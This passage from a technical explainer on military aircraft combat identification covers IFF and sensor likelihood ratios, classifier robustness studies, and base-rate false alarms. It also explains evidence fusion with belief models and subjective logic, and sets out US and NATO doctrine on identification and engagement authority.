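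| Result of the query | If the contact is a friend | If the contact is hostile |
|---|---|---|
| Valid reply | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| No reply | 0.4 | 0.9 |

Each column adds to 1 because every query ends in either a reply or silence. The designer compares the two numbers in a row to judge how strongly that result points to a friend or a hostile contact. A reply is six times as likely from a friend as from a hostile contact, while silence is only 2.25 times as likely from a hostile contact as from a friend. Ralston's 0.1 for replies from hostile contacts is illustrative, and encryption is meant to bring it close to zero.

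Ralston counts neutrals as friends, so the silence rate among friends can be 40 per cent even when most military transponders work. For example, 100 contacts might be 60 friendly military aircraft, 35 airliners and 5 hostile aircraft. If 95 per cent of the military transponders work, 57 of the friendly military aircraft reply. The other 3 and all 35 airliners are silent, so 38 of the 95 contacts that are not hostile, or 40 per cent, do not reply.

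If the hostile aircraft behave as the matrix predicts, an average of 4.5 of them will also be silent. About 11 per cent of the 42.5 silent contacts are therefore hostile. Repairing every friendly transponder would hardly change this, because the airliners would still be silent. If the airliners were all friendly military aircraft instead, fewer than 5 friends would be silent and nearly half of the silent contacts would be hostile. With the same equipment, silence is weak evidence of hostility in a busy air corridor and much stronger evidence in airspace that civilians have left.

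A designer should be wary of building a fixed meaning for a contact's silence into an agent. Someone has to give the agent an estimate of expected traffic and update it when the traffic changes.

### Checking for enemies

The check for whether a contact is hostile uses its radar signature, emissions, image, track history and behaviour. Software usually compares the radar signature, emissions and image with a library and reports the best match, which may be an aircraft type, a radar model or, in a well-designed system, "unknown". Engineers call this *non-cooperative recognition* because it needs no help from the contact.

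One method identifies an aircraft's jet engine from its radar echo. Radar waves enter the air intake and bounce off the spinning blades, which shift the echo's frequency in a pattern characteristic of the engine. The method works only from suitable angles, and it identifies the engine rather than the aircraft. The Office of Technology Assessment notes that the Boeing 757 airliner and the C-17 military transport can have the same Pratt and Whitney engine, and that not all F-16 fighters have engines from the same manufacturer.

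High-resolution radar tries to measure an aircraft's shape. An ordinary radar pulse lasts about a microsecond and is about 300 metres long, so an aircraft returns a single blurred echo. A pulse of a few nanoseconds is only about a metre long and can produce separate echoes from different parts of the aircraft. The pattern of echoes changes with the viewing angle and with the weapons the aircraft carries, so the reference library needs many entries for each aircraft type. Some types also resemble each other from certain directions. A Soviet-built Su-27 seen from directly ahead or behind looks, to the eye, much like the US Navy's F-14.

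*Emitter identification* uses the contact's own transmissions. Radar models differ in their frequencies, pulse shapes and repetition rates, which a receiver can measure without transmitting. A more ambitious version, *specific emitter identification*, aims to distinguish transmitters of the same model by tiny manufacturing differences. A match could link a contact to a particular, previously identified radar.

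*Point of origin* can be convincing evidence. If a radar plane tracks a fighter continuously from its takeoff at an enemy airfield, few people would argue that the fighter is a friend, but a gap in the track would undo that evidence.

*Behaviour* is easy to misread. In the Gulf War, American troops mistook some lost American armoured personnel carriers for Iraqi ones because the carriers were cutting across the direction of the advance. The Office of Technology Assessment also describes an informal rule of "guilt by association", by which crews who identify one aircraft in a formation as hostile treat the rest as hostile too. The rule is usually right, but it fails when one of the aircraft is a friendly fighter chasing the others.

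Identifying an aircraft's type, even with certainty, does not establish its allegiance or intent. Both sides may fly the same type, as they did in the Gulf War. An aircraft from an opposing air force may be carrying wounded soldiers or trying to surrender, and if the two countries are not at war, it may be on a routine patrol. Some officers told the Defense Science Board that deciding whether to shoot worried them most in hostile situations short of full-scale war.

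People contribute most to these two steps because they may know which air forces are operating nearby and what a pilot on that course is probably trying to do. On the assistance scale, an agent might be able to identify listed types alone with less than perfect reliability, but it could at most help judge intent.

Ralston gives invented matrices for these sources too. Putting the readings that suggest an enemy side by side shows how much their strength can vary:

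| Reading | Probability if friend | Probability if hostile | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone observes a hostile act | 0.05 | 0.4 | 8 |
| Non-cooperative recognition indicates hostile | 0.05 | 0.3 | 6 |
| A visual observer reports hostile | 0.1 | 0.5 | 5 |
| The track data network reports hostile | 0.05 | 0.2 | 4 |
| The contact breaks airspace procedures | 0.2 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| The contact does not reply to IFF | 0.4 | 0.9 | 2.25 |
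| Point of origin suggests hostile | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.3 |

The order could easily change with real data. For example, the low ratio for point of origin assumes the system traces many friends to the wrong place, which would not be true of an aircraft watched continuously since take-off. Ralston thinks getting accurate numbers is probably the hardest part of using the method, because a sensor's performance depends on range, height and viewing angle, and testing every combination is impractical. He suggests asking a panel of experts for estimates in the meantime.

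### Recognition outside the training conditions

Machine learning makes this measurement problem worse. A trained network can perform very well on images like its training images and badly on others, so a matrix measured under one set of conditions may be wrong under another.

*ATRNet-STAR* (2025) provides a large public test of this for vehicles on the ground. Its creators flew a SAR on a drone over 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of scene, at four angles and in two radar bands. They then tested 15 recognition methods, changing one condition at a time between training and testing. The table gives the best result that any method achieved:

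| Change between training and testing | Naming the vehicle (% correct) | Finding and naming it (score out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.4 | 95.5 |
| Different radar band | 89.2 | 87.5 |
| Open ground to city, factory and woodland | 33.6 | 37.2 |
| Vehicle seen from other sides | 29.0 | 28.7 |
| Radar looking down at 60° instead of 15° | 21.3 | 9.9 |

Changing the radar band barely reduced accuracy, but a new scene or a new angle greatly reduced it. The networks still did better than random guessing among 40 types, which would be right 2.5 per cent of the time, so some of what they had learned carried over, though far too little to rely on.

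Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, investigated why, using the same images. He blanked out the vehicle in every image and trained a network on the background alone. The network still named the missing vehicle correctly 63.3 per cent of the time when the training and test images came from the same scenes. On MSTAR, a set of images of ten military vehicles that researchers have used for more than 25 years, the figure was 73.3 per cent. Networks that appear to recognise vehicles on these tests could therefore be partly recognising the ground around the vehicles.

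A network given complete images scored 96.8 per cent on the scenes it had trained on but 22.8 per cent on new ones, where the background was misleading. Training and testing on the vehicle alone raised the score on new scenes to 30.8 per cent. A larger model that other researchers had trained on about 180,000 synthetic aperture radar (SAR) images did not fix the problem. When Shaya removed the vehicles and left only the background, the larger model scored 4 to 6 percentage points higher than the ordinary network.

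Shaya then varied the angle at which the radar looked down while keeping the amount of training data fixed. Average accuracy was 57 per cent when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39 per cent at 30 degrees and 26 per cent at 45. Training on several angles did not help, because each angle then had fewer images. Shaya notes that it might help with much more data.

His last experiment simulated a library with gaps. He trained a network on images of 40 vehicle types from one angle but only 30 of those types from a second angle, then tested it on images from the second angle. When the angles were 45 degrees apart, the network identified the ten missing types correctly 9.0 per cent of the time, compared with 22.4 per cent when every type was missing from the second angle. It labelled 89.5 per cent of the images of missing types as one of the 30 types included in training from that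 angle. It seems to have learned that any image from that angle must show one of those 30 types. It identified those 30 types correctly 69 per cent of the time, so a user who checked only those types would not notice the problem.

Shaya's network had the same library gap as the radar classifier in the earlier example, which always picks the closest listed type. It had no "unknown" label, so it could not give that answer. Shaya describes the wrong answers as confident, but his results count labels and do not include confidence scores. The study is a single-author preprint that relies mainly on one network design. It covers ground vehicles, so the percentages may not carry over to aircraft, but blanking out the target would be an easy test for any image classifier.

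Shaya proposes dividing the work by image angle. The system already has the angle of each image and the angles in its library, so it can compare them and pass the image to an analyst when the gap is large. This would send analysts the images on which the network is least reliable, without needing an estimate of reliability from the network itself. Shaya did not test whether analysts would do better than the network on those images.

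Specific emitter identification has a similar weakness. For *BladeSEI*, White, Jones and colleagues (2026) recorded radar pulses from 12 radios of the same model, bought in one batch to make them as alike as possible. Their best network scored above 0.98 out of 1 at telling the radios apart when the signal was about 300 times as strong as the noise. When the signal was ten times as strong as the noise, the score fell to 0.71 for one kind of pulse and 0.57 for the other. When signal and noise were equally strong, the network did little better than guessing.

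Those conditions were favourable because the training and test pulses came from the same receiver in the same session, inside a chamber that absorbs echoes. White and colleagues warn that a network may learn the quirks of the receiver or the recording session instead of those of the transmitter. To let others test for this, they used four receiver channels and recorded the radios again the next day, once as before and once after heating them. They have not yet published such tests themselves.

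Broader work on identifying radio transmitters suggests the concern is justified. In *Deep Learning based Cross-Receiver Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification Under Varying Channels* (2026), changing the receiver reduced accuracy by at least 25 per cent, although calibrating the signals to match the original receiver recovered almost all the loss. The best method in *Cross-Receiver Generalization for RF Fingerprint Identification via Feature Disentanglement and Adversarial Training* (2025) averaged about 79 per cent accuracy over three later days on receivers it had not been trained on. *TrustAgent-RFF* (2026) leaves the classifier unchanged and adds a check of how reliable each prediction is. If such checks work, they could show an operator which identifications to doubt, as an average accuracy figure cannot.

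### Why half the alarms can be wrong

A classifier's alarms can often be false even if it performs as well in the field as in testing. Suppose that 5 of 100 contacts are hostile, and that a classifier flags 95 per cent of the hostile contacts and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others. On average, it flags 4.75 of the 5 hostile contacts and 4.75 of the 95 others. Half of its flags are therefore wrong, although it classifies 95 per cent of all contacts correctly.

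In the matrix, a hostile contact is 19 times as likely to be flagged as any other contact, but there are 19 other contacts for every hostile one, so half of the flags are wrong. That share would fall to 5 per cent if half of the contacts were hostile and rise to 84 per cent if only 1 in 100 were. For 99 per cent of the flags to be correct with 5 hostile contacts in 100, the classifier could wrongly flag only about 1 in 2,000 of the others.

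On average, the classifier leaves 90.5 contacts unflagged, including only 0.25 hostile ones, or about 0.3 per cent. It is therefore much better at narrowing down which contacts need attention than at deciding which are hostile. A person could closely examine nine or ten flagged contacts instead of a hundred, but would need another source of evidence, because looking again at the classifier's output would not separate the true flags from the false ones.

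Even this arrangement would be weaker if changed conditions made the classifier less accurate. If it caught 70 per cent of hostile contacts and wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the others, 73 per cent of its flags would be wrong and it would miss, on average, 1.5 of the 5 hostile contacts. The operator's screen might not show that the error rates had changed.

Ralston also accounts for how serious each mistake is. To set the threshold for labeling a contact "hostile" rather than "unknown, assume enemy", his method multiplies the number of friends per hostile contact by how many times worse it is to call a friend "hostile" than to stop at "assume enemy" for a real enemy. The evidence must be at least that many times as likely from a hostile contact as from a friend. In his example, there are 9 friends per hostile contact and he assumes the first mistake is 9 times worse, so the threshold is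 81. Under the same assumption, the 100 contacts above would require a ratio of 171, and the classifier's flag provides only 19.

The strongest single reading in Ralston's matrices has a ratio of 8, far below 81. When he raised the share of friends to 99 per cent, even his four main sensors together could never justify the label "hostile". When most traffic is friendly or civilian, a single classifier will rarely provide enough evidence to declare a contact hostile, however accurate it looks in testing.

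## Correlating reports and combining evidence

Crews therefore need several reports about the same contact, and putting them together takes two operations. *Association* means deciding which track a report belongs to, and *combination* means merging the reports on one track into a single estimate of the contact's identity. Combination is mostly arithmetic, which software does well, but the result is only useful if every report has been assigned to the right track.

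### A correct report on the wrong track

Suppose a radar correctly recognises an enemy bomber while an airliner is flying a few kilometres away, and the software attaches the report to the airliner's track. Testing the radar more thoroughly would not reveal the problem, because its report was correct. The airliner's track now contains strong evidence that the aircraft is hostile, and the bomber's track lacks it. If the software also attaches the next report on the bomber to the airliner's track, the two reports will agree and the software will assign a higher confidence to the false identity.

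Even occasionally attaching reports to the wrong track takes away much of a sensor's value. The classifier in the earlier example was 19 times as likely to flag a hostile contact as any other. If it reports equally often on two neighbouring contacts, one hostile and one not, and the software attaches 80 per cent of the reports to the right track, then on average 77 per cent of the reports on the hostile track will be flags, compared with 23 per cent on the other. The ratio falls from 19 to about 3.3. If the software attaches 99 per cent of the reports correctly, the ratio is about 16.

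*A Transferable Belief Model Approach to Combat Identification*, by William Farrell, an engineer at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, describes a cautious way to associate reports with tracks. The software attaches a report to a track only if their positions match and the report is highly unlikely to match any other track. It judges the match by the *Mahalanobis distance*, the gap between two estimates relative to their uncertainty. A gap of two kilometres is consistent with a match if either position could be two kilometres out, but it practically rules out a match if both are accurate to 50 metres.

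Someone has to choose how closely a report must match a track before it is attached. A strict threshold leaves some reports unattached, while a loose one puts some on the wrong track. For identification, a misplaced report is usually the worse error because it can make a harmless aircraft look hostile, whereas an unattached report leaves a track less certain than it could have been.

### Late reports, gaps and crossing tracks

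The most informative evidence, such as an image, may arrive long after a sensor collected it. In one of Farrell's examples, an image taken at minute 70 reaches the identification software at minute 150. The software finds the tracks that were clearly separate from all others at minute 70, which are A, B and D. It excludes track C, which was clearly separate only until minute 60. The image's location matches track A, so the software attaches the image to that track.

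The software then has to carry A's identity forward to the present, minute 150, but tracks A and B came too close together at minute 140 to tell apart. The software therefore cannot determine from the image which aircraft is which now. The image still changes the identity estimates for both, including B, which does not appear in it. A crew that compared the image with the positions on the current screen could easily attach it to the wrong aircraft.

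Few operators could reconstruct 80 minutes of movements from memory, so software should do this. Farrell's method saves each track as a series of segments and records when tracks merged and separated. It also keeps a searchable index of the periods when each track was clear of the others, so the software doesn't have to replay every radar update when a late report arrives.

Gaps in tracking create a similar problem. When a new track appears after the radar has lost an aircraft, software can try to *stitch* it to the old one. It first checks which lost aircraft could have reached the new position in the time available, then compares their identity evidence with any gathered on the new track. Stitching carries over the old track's history, including its point of origin. If the match is wrong, the aircraft is given another aircraft's history, and an operator who sees "took off from an enemy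 airfield" beside the track may not realise that the software inferred the connection.

Crossing tracks are harder still. Suppose the crew has identified an adversary and a civilian aircraft, and the two then pass so close that the radar cannot separate them. When they fly apart, the crew still has two tracks and two identities, but can no longer tell from their positions which identity belongs to which track.

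According to Farrell, systems have historically handled this in one of two ways. Some mark both tracks as unknown, which discards everything the crew had learned, including that neither aircraft was a friend. Others leave the old labels in place, which gives each label a 50 per cent chance of being wrong. Farrell instead gives both tracks the same estimate, "adversary or civilian", until new evidence distinguishes them. If a camera later shows that one is civilian, the software can infer that the other is probably the adversary.

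In Farrell's example, the software declares two tracks ambiguous when a distance measure based on three position and three velocity coordinates falls below 10.645. If both tracks were following the same object, random errors would push the measure above that value about one time in ten. The software treats the tracks as separate again only when the measure rises above 12.592, so a pair near the limit does not keep switching back and forth.

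Asking an operator to confirm the identities after a crossing would add little if the operator sees only the same two tracks. On the assistance scale, neither the software nor the operator can do this task without new information. The operator can still help by pointing another sensor at one of the aircraft or sending a fighter to look.

### Combining two reports that disagree

Once the reports are assigned to the correct track, the software can combine them. Farrell uses the *transferable belief model*, which Philippe Smets published in 1990. The model represents each report as a set of *belief masses* that add up to 1. Each mass goes to a single identity or a group of identities. For example, if a sensor rules out "friend" but cannot distinguish "enemy" from "neutral", its mass goes to the pair "enemy or neutral". Mass on the group of all possible identities represents ignorance.

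Ignorance is harder to express with ordinary probabilities than with belief masses. A source with no evidence might assign a probability of one third each to friend, enemy and neutral, but so might a source with good evidence that all three are equally likely. With belief masses, the first source assigns all its mass to the set of three identities, and the second assigns a third to each identity.

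For the silent aircraft in the opening example, the report of an enemy type might assign 0.6 to enemy and leave 0.4 as ignorance, while the report of a returning friendly aircraft might assign 0.5 to friend and leave 0.5 as ignorance.

If both reports are reliable and both concern this aircraft, the software uses the *conjunctive* rule, which corresponds to "and". It multiplies each mass in one report by each mass in the other and gives the product to whatever the two have in common:

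| | Friend 0.5 | Ignorance 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy 0.6 | Conflict 0.30 | Enemy 0.30 |
| Ignorance 0.4 | Friend 0.20 | Ignorance 0.20 |

Combining enemy with ignorance gives enemy, because ignorance does not rule out any identity. Enemy and friend have no identity in common, so their product becomes conflict, which the model assigns to the *empty set*, meaning none of the listed identities.

Dempster-Shafer theory, an older framework, starts with the same multiplication but then removes the conflict and scales up the rest until it adds to 1, a step called *renormalisation*. Here the software divides each remaining mass by 0.7, which raises the mass on enemy from 0.30 to 0.43.

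Neither set of masses is a probability that someone could base a decision on. Smets's model therefore ends by converting the masses into a *pignistic probability*, from the Latin for a bet. The conversion divides the ignorance equally among the three identities and then removes the conflict. For enemy, this gives (0.30 + 0.20 ÷ 3) ÷ 0.7, or about 0.52.

| | Conflict kept | Renormalised | Pignistic |
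|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| Friend | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| Neutral | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Ignorance | 0.20 | 0.29 | Shared out |
| Conflict | 0.30 | Removed | Removed |

Either figure for enemy would mislead an operator who saw it alone. The enemy mass of 0.30 comes from a fairly strong report that another report contradicts, but it looks like weak evidence. The renormalised 0.43 doesn't show the contradiction, and a single source with mixed evidence could have produced the same masses.

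The pignistic probability of 0.52 doesn't show the contradiction between the reports or the remaining ignorance. It also depends on how many identities are listed. The same two reports would give enemy 0.57 if only friend and enemy were listed, and 0.50 if a fourth identity were added. Neither report mentioned neutral, which gets 0.10 only because the calculation divides the ignorance equally among the listed identities.

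### What conflict can mean

Farrell justifies his choice of model with a puzzle by the mathematician Lotfi Zadeh, which shows how much conflict renormalisation can hide. One doctor thinks a patient's headaches are 99 per cent likely to come from a migraine and 1 per cent from a stroke. Another gives allergies 99 per cent and stroke 1 per cent. Stroke is the only diagnosis both consider possible, so renormalisation gives it a belief of 100 per cent. The transferable belief model gives stroke 0.01 per cent and leaves 99.99 per cent as conflict.

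Farrell concludes that the patient probably has something that neither doctor considered, but one of the doctors could also be wrong. The absurd result depends on each doctor completely ruling out the other's diagnosis. If each moved a single percentage point from the favoured diagnosis to ignorance, renormalisation would give migraine and allergies about 49 per cent each and stroke 1.5 per cent. A designer should therefore be reluctant to let any sensor rule out an identity entirely.

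For an aircraft, conflict could mean that its type is missing from the list, a sensor is faulty, an enemy is imitating a friend, or one of the reports belongs to another track. An operator cannot tell which from the number. In the running example, the operator might reasonably check the association first.

The pignistic formula removes conflict, so it too gives stroke a probability of 100 per cent in Zadeh's example of the doctors. Smets's model keeps the conflict until the formula is applied, but the operator will see the conflict only if the display shows it separately from the probability.

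### Combining estimates after tracks cross

The conjunctive rule would be wrong for two tracks that have crossed, because it is no longer clear which evidence belongs to which aircraft. The *disjunctive* ("or") rule requires only that at least one set of evidence applies. It assigns each product to the set of all possibilities that either report allowed.

Farrell gives an example with two categories, which can stand for adversary and civilian. Before the crossing, one track has masses of 0.9 for adversary and 0.1 for civilian, and the other has the reverse. Afterwards, each track has 0.09 for adversary, 0.09 for civilian and 0.82 for "adversary or civilian". Each identity then has a pignistic probability of 0.5 on both tracks, so the software no longer rates either identity as more likely.

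A sensor then observes one of the aircraft clearly and reports 0.9 civilian and 0.1 adversary. The track this report belongs to is known, so the software uses the conjunctive rule again. The result is 0.819 civilian, 0.091 adversary and 0.09 conflict. After the last step, the probability that this aircraft is civilian is 0.9.

The inference about the other aircraft is weaker. If the crew knew that there was one adversary and one civilian, the other aircraft would be 90 per cent likely to be the adversary. But the identities before the crossing were only 90 per cent certain. If those errors were independent, a probability calculation gives about a 76 per cent chance that the other aircraft is an adversary. To make this inference, the software has to keep a record that the tracks were once entangled. The shared estimate alone would leave the other aircraft at 50 per cent.

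In the running example, if only one of the two reports may apply to the silent aircraft, the software uses the disjunctive rule and gives 0.30 to "enemy or friend" and 0.70 to ignorance. The pignistic probability is then 0.38 for enemy, 0.38 for friend and 0.23 for neutral. This makes the reports almost useless for choosing an identity, which is reasonable for evidence that may belong to another aircraft.

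Farrell also considers how much detail to show. His method arranges identities in a tree, with broad categories at the top and specific types at the bottom, and reports the broadest categories that keep the loss of information within a set limit. In a test with real evidence on maximum speed, maximum altitude and friend-or-foe status, 19 of the 754 most specific types remained possible. The software reported these as two categories one level up, which lost no information. Merging them into one category at the next level would have exceeded the 5 per cent limit.

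### Subjective logic

Belief masses distinguish weak evidence from contradictory evidence, but an operator with seconds to spare needs a simpler form. *Subjective logic*, which the computer scientist Audun Jøsang set out in *A Logic for Uncertain Probabilities*, builds on Dempster-Shafer theory. It describes an opinion about a statement, such as "this contact is an enemy", with three numbers:

- belief (b), the support for the statement
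- disbelief (d), the support for its being false
- uncertainty (u), the part that the evidence leaves open

Belief (b), disbelief (d) and uncertainty (u) always add to 1. To turn them into a probability, the software also needs a *base rate* (a), the probability of the statement before any evidence. The probability is P = b + a × u, so the base rate determines how much of the uncertainty counts towards the statement. *Subjective Logic* (Jøsang, 2016) gives an example with belief 0.4, disbelief 0.2, uncertainty 0.4 and a base rate of 0.9, which produces a probability of 0.76. If the statement is that a contact is an enemy, and only 5 in 100 contacts are, the base rate is 0.05 and the same evidence produces 0.42.

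For yes-or-no questions, designers often set the base rate to 0.5, as *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) notes. A contact with no evidence either way (b = 0, d = 0, u = 1) then has a probability of 0.5, and so does a contact with equally strong evidence on both sides (b = 0.5, d = 0.5, u = 0).

Jøsang, Cho and Chen (2018), in *Uncertainty Characteristics of Subjective Opinions*, call the lack of evidence *vacuity* and the presence of contradictory evidence *dissonance*. They trace vacuity to causes such as missing information or a broken sensor, and dissonance to causes such as a changing situation or deliberate deception. Vacuity is a reason to collect more evidence of any kind, while dissonance requires the crew to find out why the evidence conflicts, perhaps by checking the association or looking for signs of deception.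 An operator whose display shows only "50 per cent" cannot tell which response is needed.

Jøsang and colleagues also calculate the three numbers from counts of observations. Belief is the number of observations for the statement divided by the total number of observations plus a constant. Disbelief is the number against it divided by the same sum, and uncertainty is the constant divided by that sum. If the constant is 2, four observations on each side give belief 0.4, disbelief 0.4 and uncertainty 0.2. Forty-nine on each side give 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. The probability is 0.5 in both cases, but the operator can see from the lower uncertainty in the second that more observations of the same kind are unlikely to settle the question.

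Identification usually has more than two possible answers. *Multi-Source Fusion Operations in Subjective Logic* (2018) describes opinions with a separate belief and base rate for each value and one shared uncertainty. To combine them, software can use *cumulative fusion*, which treats each source as additional evidence. For each identity, the formula in *Subjective Logic Encodings* (2025), a paper on combining labels from different annotators, is:

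b = (b₁u₂ + b₂u₁) ÷ (u₁ + u₂ − u₁u₂)

For the silent aircraft, this gives enemy 0.43, friend 0.29 and uncertainty 0.29, the same as Dempster-Shafer renormalisation, although the two methods do not always agree. Here both remove the separate figure for conflict, so the operator could infer from the competing beliefs that the evidence is mixed, but not that two sources contradicted each other.

The base rates can change which identity ranks first. Suppose the traffic is the earlier mix of 60 friendly military aircraft, 35 airliners and 5 hostile aircraft. If the software divides the uncertainty from the same two reports in those proportions instead of equally, friend rises to 0.46 and enemy, which had ranked first, falls to 0.44.

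Some researchers doubt that subjective logic adds much. In *Can we trust subjective logic for information fusion?*, Dezert, Tchamova and colleagues (2014) argue that belief, disbelief and uncertainty are equivalent to an interval that Dempster-Shafer theory already provides. With belief 0.10, disbelief 0.40 and uncertainty 0.50, the probability lies between 0.10 and 0.60. Turning that interval into one number requires an assumption. For example, a base rate of one half gives 0.35, while a base rate of one third gives 0.27. There are many methods for choosing a single probability, and Dezert and colleagues see no consensus on which is best.

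Jøsang objects to treating belief values as limits on a probability because nobody can know the probability of a real event, or its limits, with certainty. Dezert and colleagues find this objection questionable, since the limits follow mathematically once the masses are known. Both positions are reasonable, because the mathematics is sound but in practice the masses are estimates. An interval on a display would still show how much depends on the base rate. For the silent aircraft, the interval for enemy would run from 0.43 to 0.71, but it would also not show the conflict that renormalisation had removed.

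### A display that shows each sensor

A display that shows each sensor's assessment beside the combined one lets an operator see when sensor readings conflict. *Ethical Human-AI Agent Interface Considerations* (Couch and Miller, 2025), a presentation from the US Air Force Institute of Technology, proposes such a display for cockpits. For each class of contact, the software calculates how strongly the signals count for and against it, then combines the results into overall values. The display uses the three parts of subjective logic, so incomplete information appears as ignorance instead of as evidence for or against the class.

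Couch and Miller give two examples, a clearly friendly aircraft and a contact on which the sensors disagree. In the second, one reading suggests neutral, others strongly suggest enemy, and the overall belief is enemy. The pilot can use knowledge of the situation to decide which sensors to rely on, or can seek more information, before making the final identification.

Showing which sensor produced the evidence would help a pilot who has information the software lacks. For example, the pilot might distrust an engine-recognition reading taken from a bad angle, or know that a friendly squadron flies the same type of aircraft as the enemy. An overall score alone would not let the pilot apply that knowledge.

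The display would miss some errors because a misplaced report looks suspicious only if another report contradicts it. A track with a single, wrongly attached report would show no disagreement. Farrell warns that an operator could make a catastrophic error if they do not know that tracks became ambiguous after the software attached the evidence. A designer could show, next to each sensor's identification, when the sensor collected the evidence and whether the track has since crossed another.

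More detail also takes longer to read, and Couch and Miller list too little time among the threats to a person's control of a decision. They report no user trial, so their proposal does not show whether pilots would identify aircraft more accurately with the display or how much longer they would take.

### Double counting and the choice of belief values

The conjunctive rule and cumulative fusion both assume that sources are independent, but military networks relay reports. Suppose the software receives the type report on the silent aircraft twice, once directly from a radar plane and once through a ground station, and counts it as two reports. Under the conjunctive rule, the belief that the aircraft is an enemy, based on that one observation, rises from 0.60 to 0.84. After the software adds the friendly report, the pignistic probability of an enemy is 0.77 instead of 0.52.

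Cumulative fusion is less sensitive to repeated reports but has the same fault. Counting the report twice raises belief in enemy from 0.60 to 0.75, and counting it three times raises it to 0.82. *Subjective Logic Encodings* explains that uncertainty tends towards zero as the software fuses more opinions. This is appropriate when each opinion contains new evidence, but fusing the same report repeatedly also reduces uncertainty, even though it adds no evidence.

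Labelling each report with its original source would let software discard exact copies. Partial dependence between reports is harder to correct. For example, two classifiers may use different radars but the same incomplete library, so they are likely to misidentify the same unlisted aircraft in the same way. Stitching tracks together can also cause double counting. If the software used an aircraft's type to link a new track to an old one, the matching type is no longer independent confirmation of the aircraft's identity.

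Farrell derives some of the belief values, or masses, from measurements. In one example, the software estimates an aircraft's maximum speed as a bell curve and compares it with ranges that someone must first set from the known speeds of different vehicles. About 90 per cent of the curve falls in the range for fixed-wing aircraft and 10 per cent in the range for missiles, so those become the masses.

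For an intercepted signal, Farrell assigns the software's confidence to "military aircraft" and the remainder to the empty set, meaning none of the listed types. If two such reports each indicate military aircraft with 90 per cent confidence, the conjunctive rule gives 0.81 to military aircraft and 0.19 to conflict, even though the reports agree. Assigning the remainder to ignorance instead would give 0.99 to military aircraft and none to conflict. A designer who wants operators to treat conflict as a warning therefore has to decide whether each sensor's remaining doubt means "none of the listed types" or ignorance.

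Copying a classifier's accuracy straight into an opinion would also be a mistake, because it ignores the base rate. A classifier that is right 95 per cent of the time would give belief 0.95, disbelief 0.05 and uncertainty 0. With no uncertainty, the base rate drops out of the formula and the probability of enemy is 0.95. But when only 5 in 100 contacts were hostile, half of that classifier's flags were wrong, so the correct probability was 0.5.

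Subjective logic allows for unreliable sources through an operation called *trust discounting*, which moves some of a source's belief into uncertainty according to how reliable the source is. If a designer halves the trust placed in the type report on the silent aircraft, reducing its enemy mass from 0.6 to 0.3, the pignistic probability of enemy falls from 0.52 to 0.31 and that of friend rises from 0.38 to 0.55. A setting that an engineer may have chosen long before the aircraft appeared has changed the leading identity from enemy to friend, with no change in the sensor reports.

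## Who may declare a target hostile and who may fire

Nobody may fire on a contact based only on an estimate of its identity, however well-founded. US doctrine divides permission to fire into three authorities, which a commander can give to different people. *Identification authority* is the right to assign an identity to a track. *Commit authority* is the right to assign a weapon to the track, for example by sending a fighter to intercept it or telling a missile battery to prepare to engage. *Engagement authority* is the right to order the shot.

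In the running example, a controller with commit authority could send the patrol towards the silent aircraft while its identity was still "unknown". The patrol would get a closer look but would need permission to fire from whoever held engagement authority.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff added a substantial discussion of the three authorities to the 2007 edition of their counterair doctrine. The authorities remain in later revisions, including those of 2017 and 2023. In *Point Defense of Air Bases*, an advisory of April 2025, the U.S. Air Force (2025) still lists them as "ID, commit, and engagement". The advisory is valid for two years and interprets existing doctrine, but is not itself authoritative.

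### How commanders pass the authorities down

The joint force commander, who leads the forces of all the services in an operation, appoints an *area air defence commander*. Under *JP 3-01*, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's counterair publication, this officer works with the commanders of the air, land and sea forces to develop the identification procedures and authorities, which the joint force commander then approves. A large theatre may be split into regions and sectors, each with a commander who can receive some of these authorities.

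The U.S. Air Force advises commanders to delegate the authority to declare a target hostile and the authority to fire to the lowest practical level that the rules of engagement and the air defence plan allow. It considers the staff of a ground radar centre, or an air battle manager aboard a radar plane, capable of holding a regional or sector commander's authority. The area commander sets conditions on how they may use it, based on the threat and the complexity of the engagements. An air base commander may also receive authority to use the base's own weapons inside a defined zone around it.

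When targets are hard to identify, the authority to engage them moves back up the chain of command. In *Counterair Operations*, the U.S. Air Force (2019) notes that when combat identification is constrained, the radar centre may be the lowest tactical level allowed to engage enemy aircraft and missiles. A fighter crew with the best view of a contact might therefore still need the centre's permission to engage. The Air Force updated this publication in June 2023, mostly with minor changes.

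Any region or sector that uses Army missile units must have an *air defence artillery fire control officer*, who carries decisions between services as the single point of contact between those units and the controlling authority. The Joint Chiefs of Staff want this officer to have a dedicated position with a display of the shared air picture and voice links, so that clearing a unit to fire does not introduce errors. They also describe an arrangement in which a higher headquarters mostly watches, and assigns targets directly only to distribute fire properly or to stop a unit from engaging a friendly aircraft.

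NATO has a similar structure. The UK government's *AJP-3.3 bite-size doctrine*, a summary of the alliance's air and space doctrine, describes centralised control with decentralised execution under a single air component commander. The latest edition of NATO's *AJP-3.3.5*, on airspace control, added AWACS, the airborne radar plane, as an identification authority. Its crew may therefore declare what a track is, but they need a separate grant of engagement authority to order a shot.

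Delegation matters for automation because an agent that identified the silent aircraft ten seconds sooner would be of little use to a patrol that then had to wait two minutes for permission to fire. The analyst Benjamin Lambeth describes a similar problem in an account, reprinted by the U.S. Air Force, of the first six months of major combat in Afghanistan. New technology had cut the time between spotting a target and being able to strike it, in some cases from hours to minutes. But so many requests went to senior leaders for approval that the whole process became longer, and some fast-moving targets escaped. Lambeth was writing about strikes on ground targets, and the Air Force notes that this degree of central control is much rarer in counterair operations.

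Some of that delay is justified. A sector commander may know about a returning formation or a diplomatic flight that a battery's crew does not. The Air Force acknowledges that political considerations will sometimes outweigh military ones, but warns that crews who get used to asking for approval may hesitate when they should act.

### What counts as an identification

The person with identification authority applies criteria that commanders have set in advance. These can require positive identification, which is based on evidence about the object itself, or procedural identification, which is based on whether the object follows the agreed routes, heights and times.

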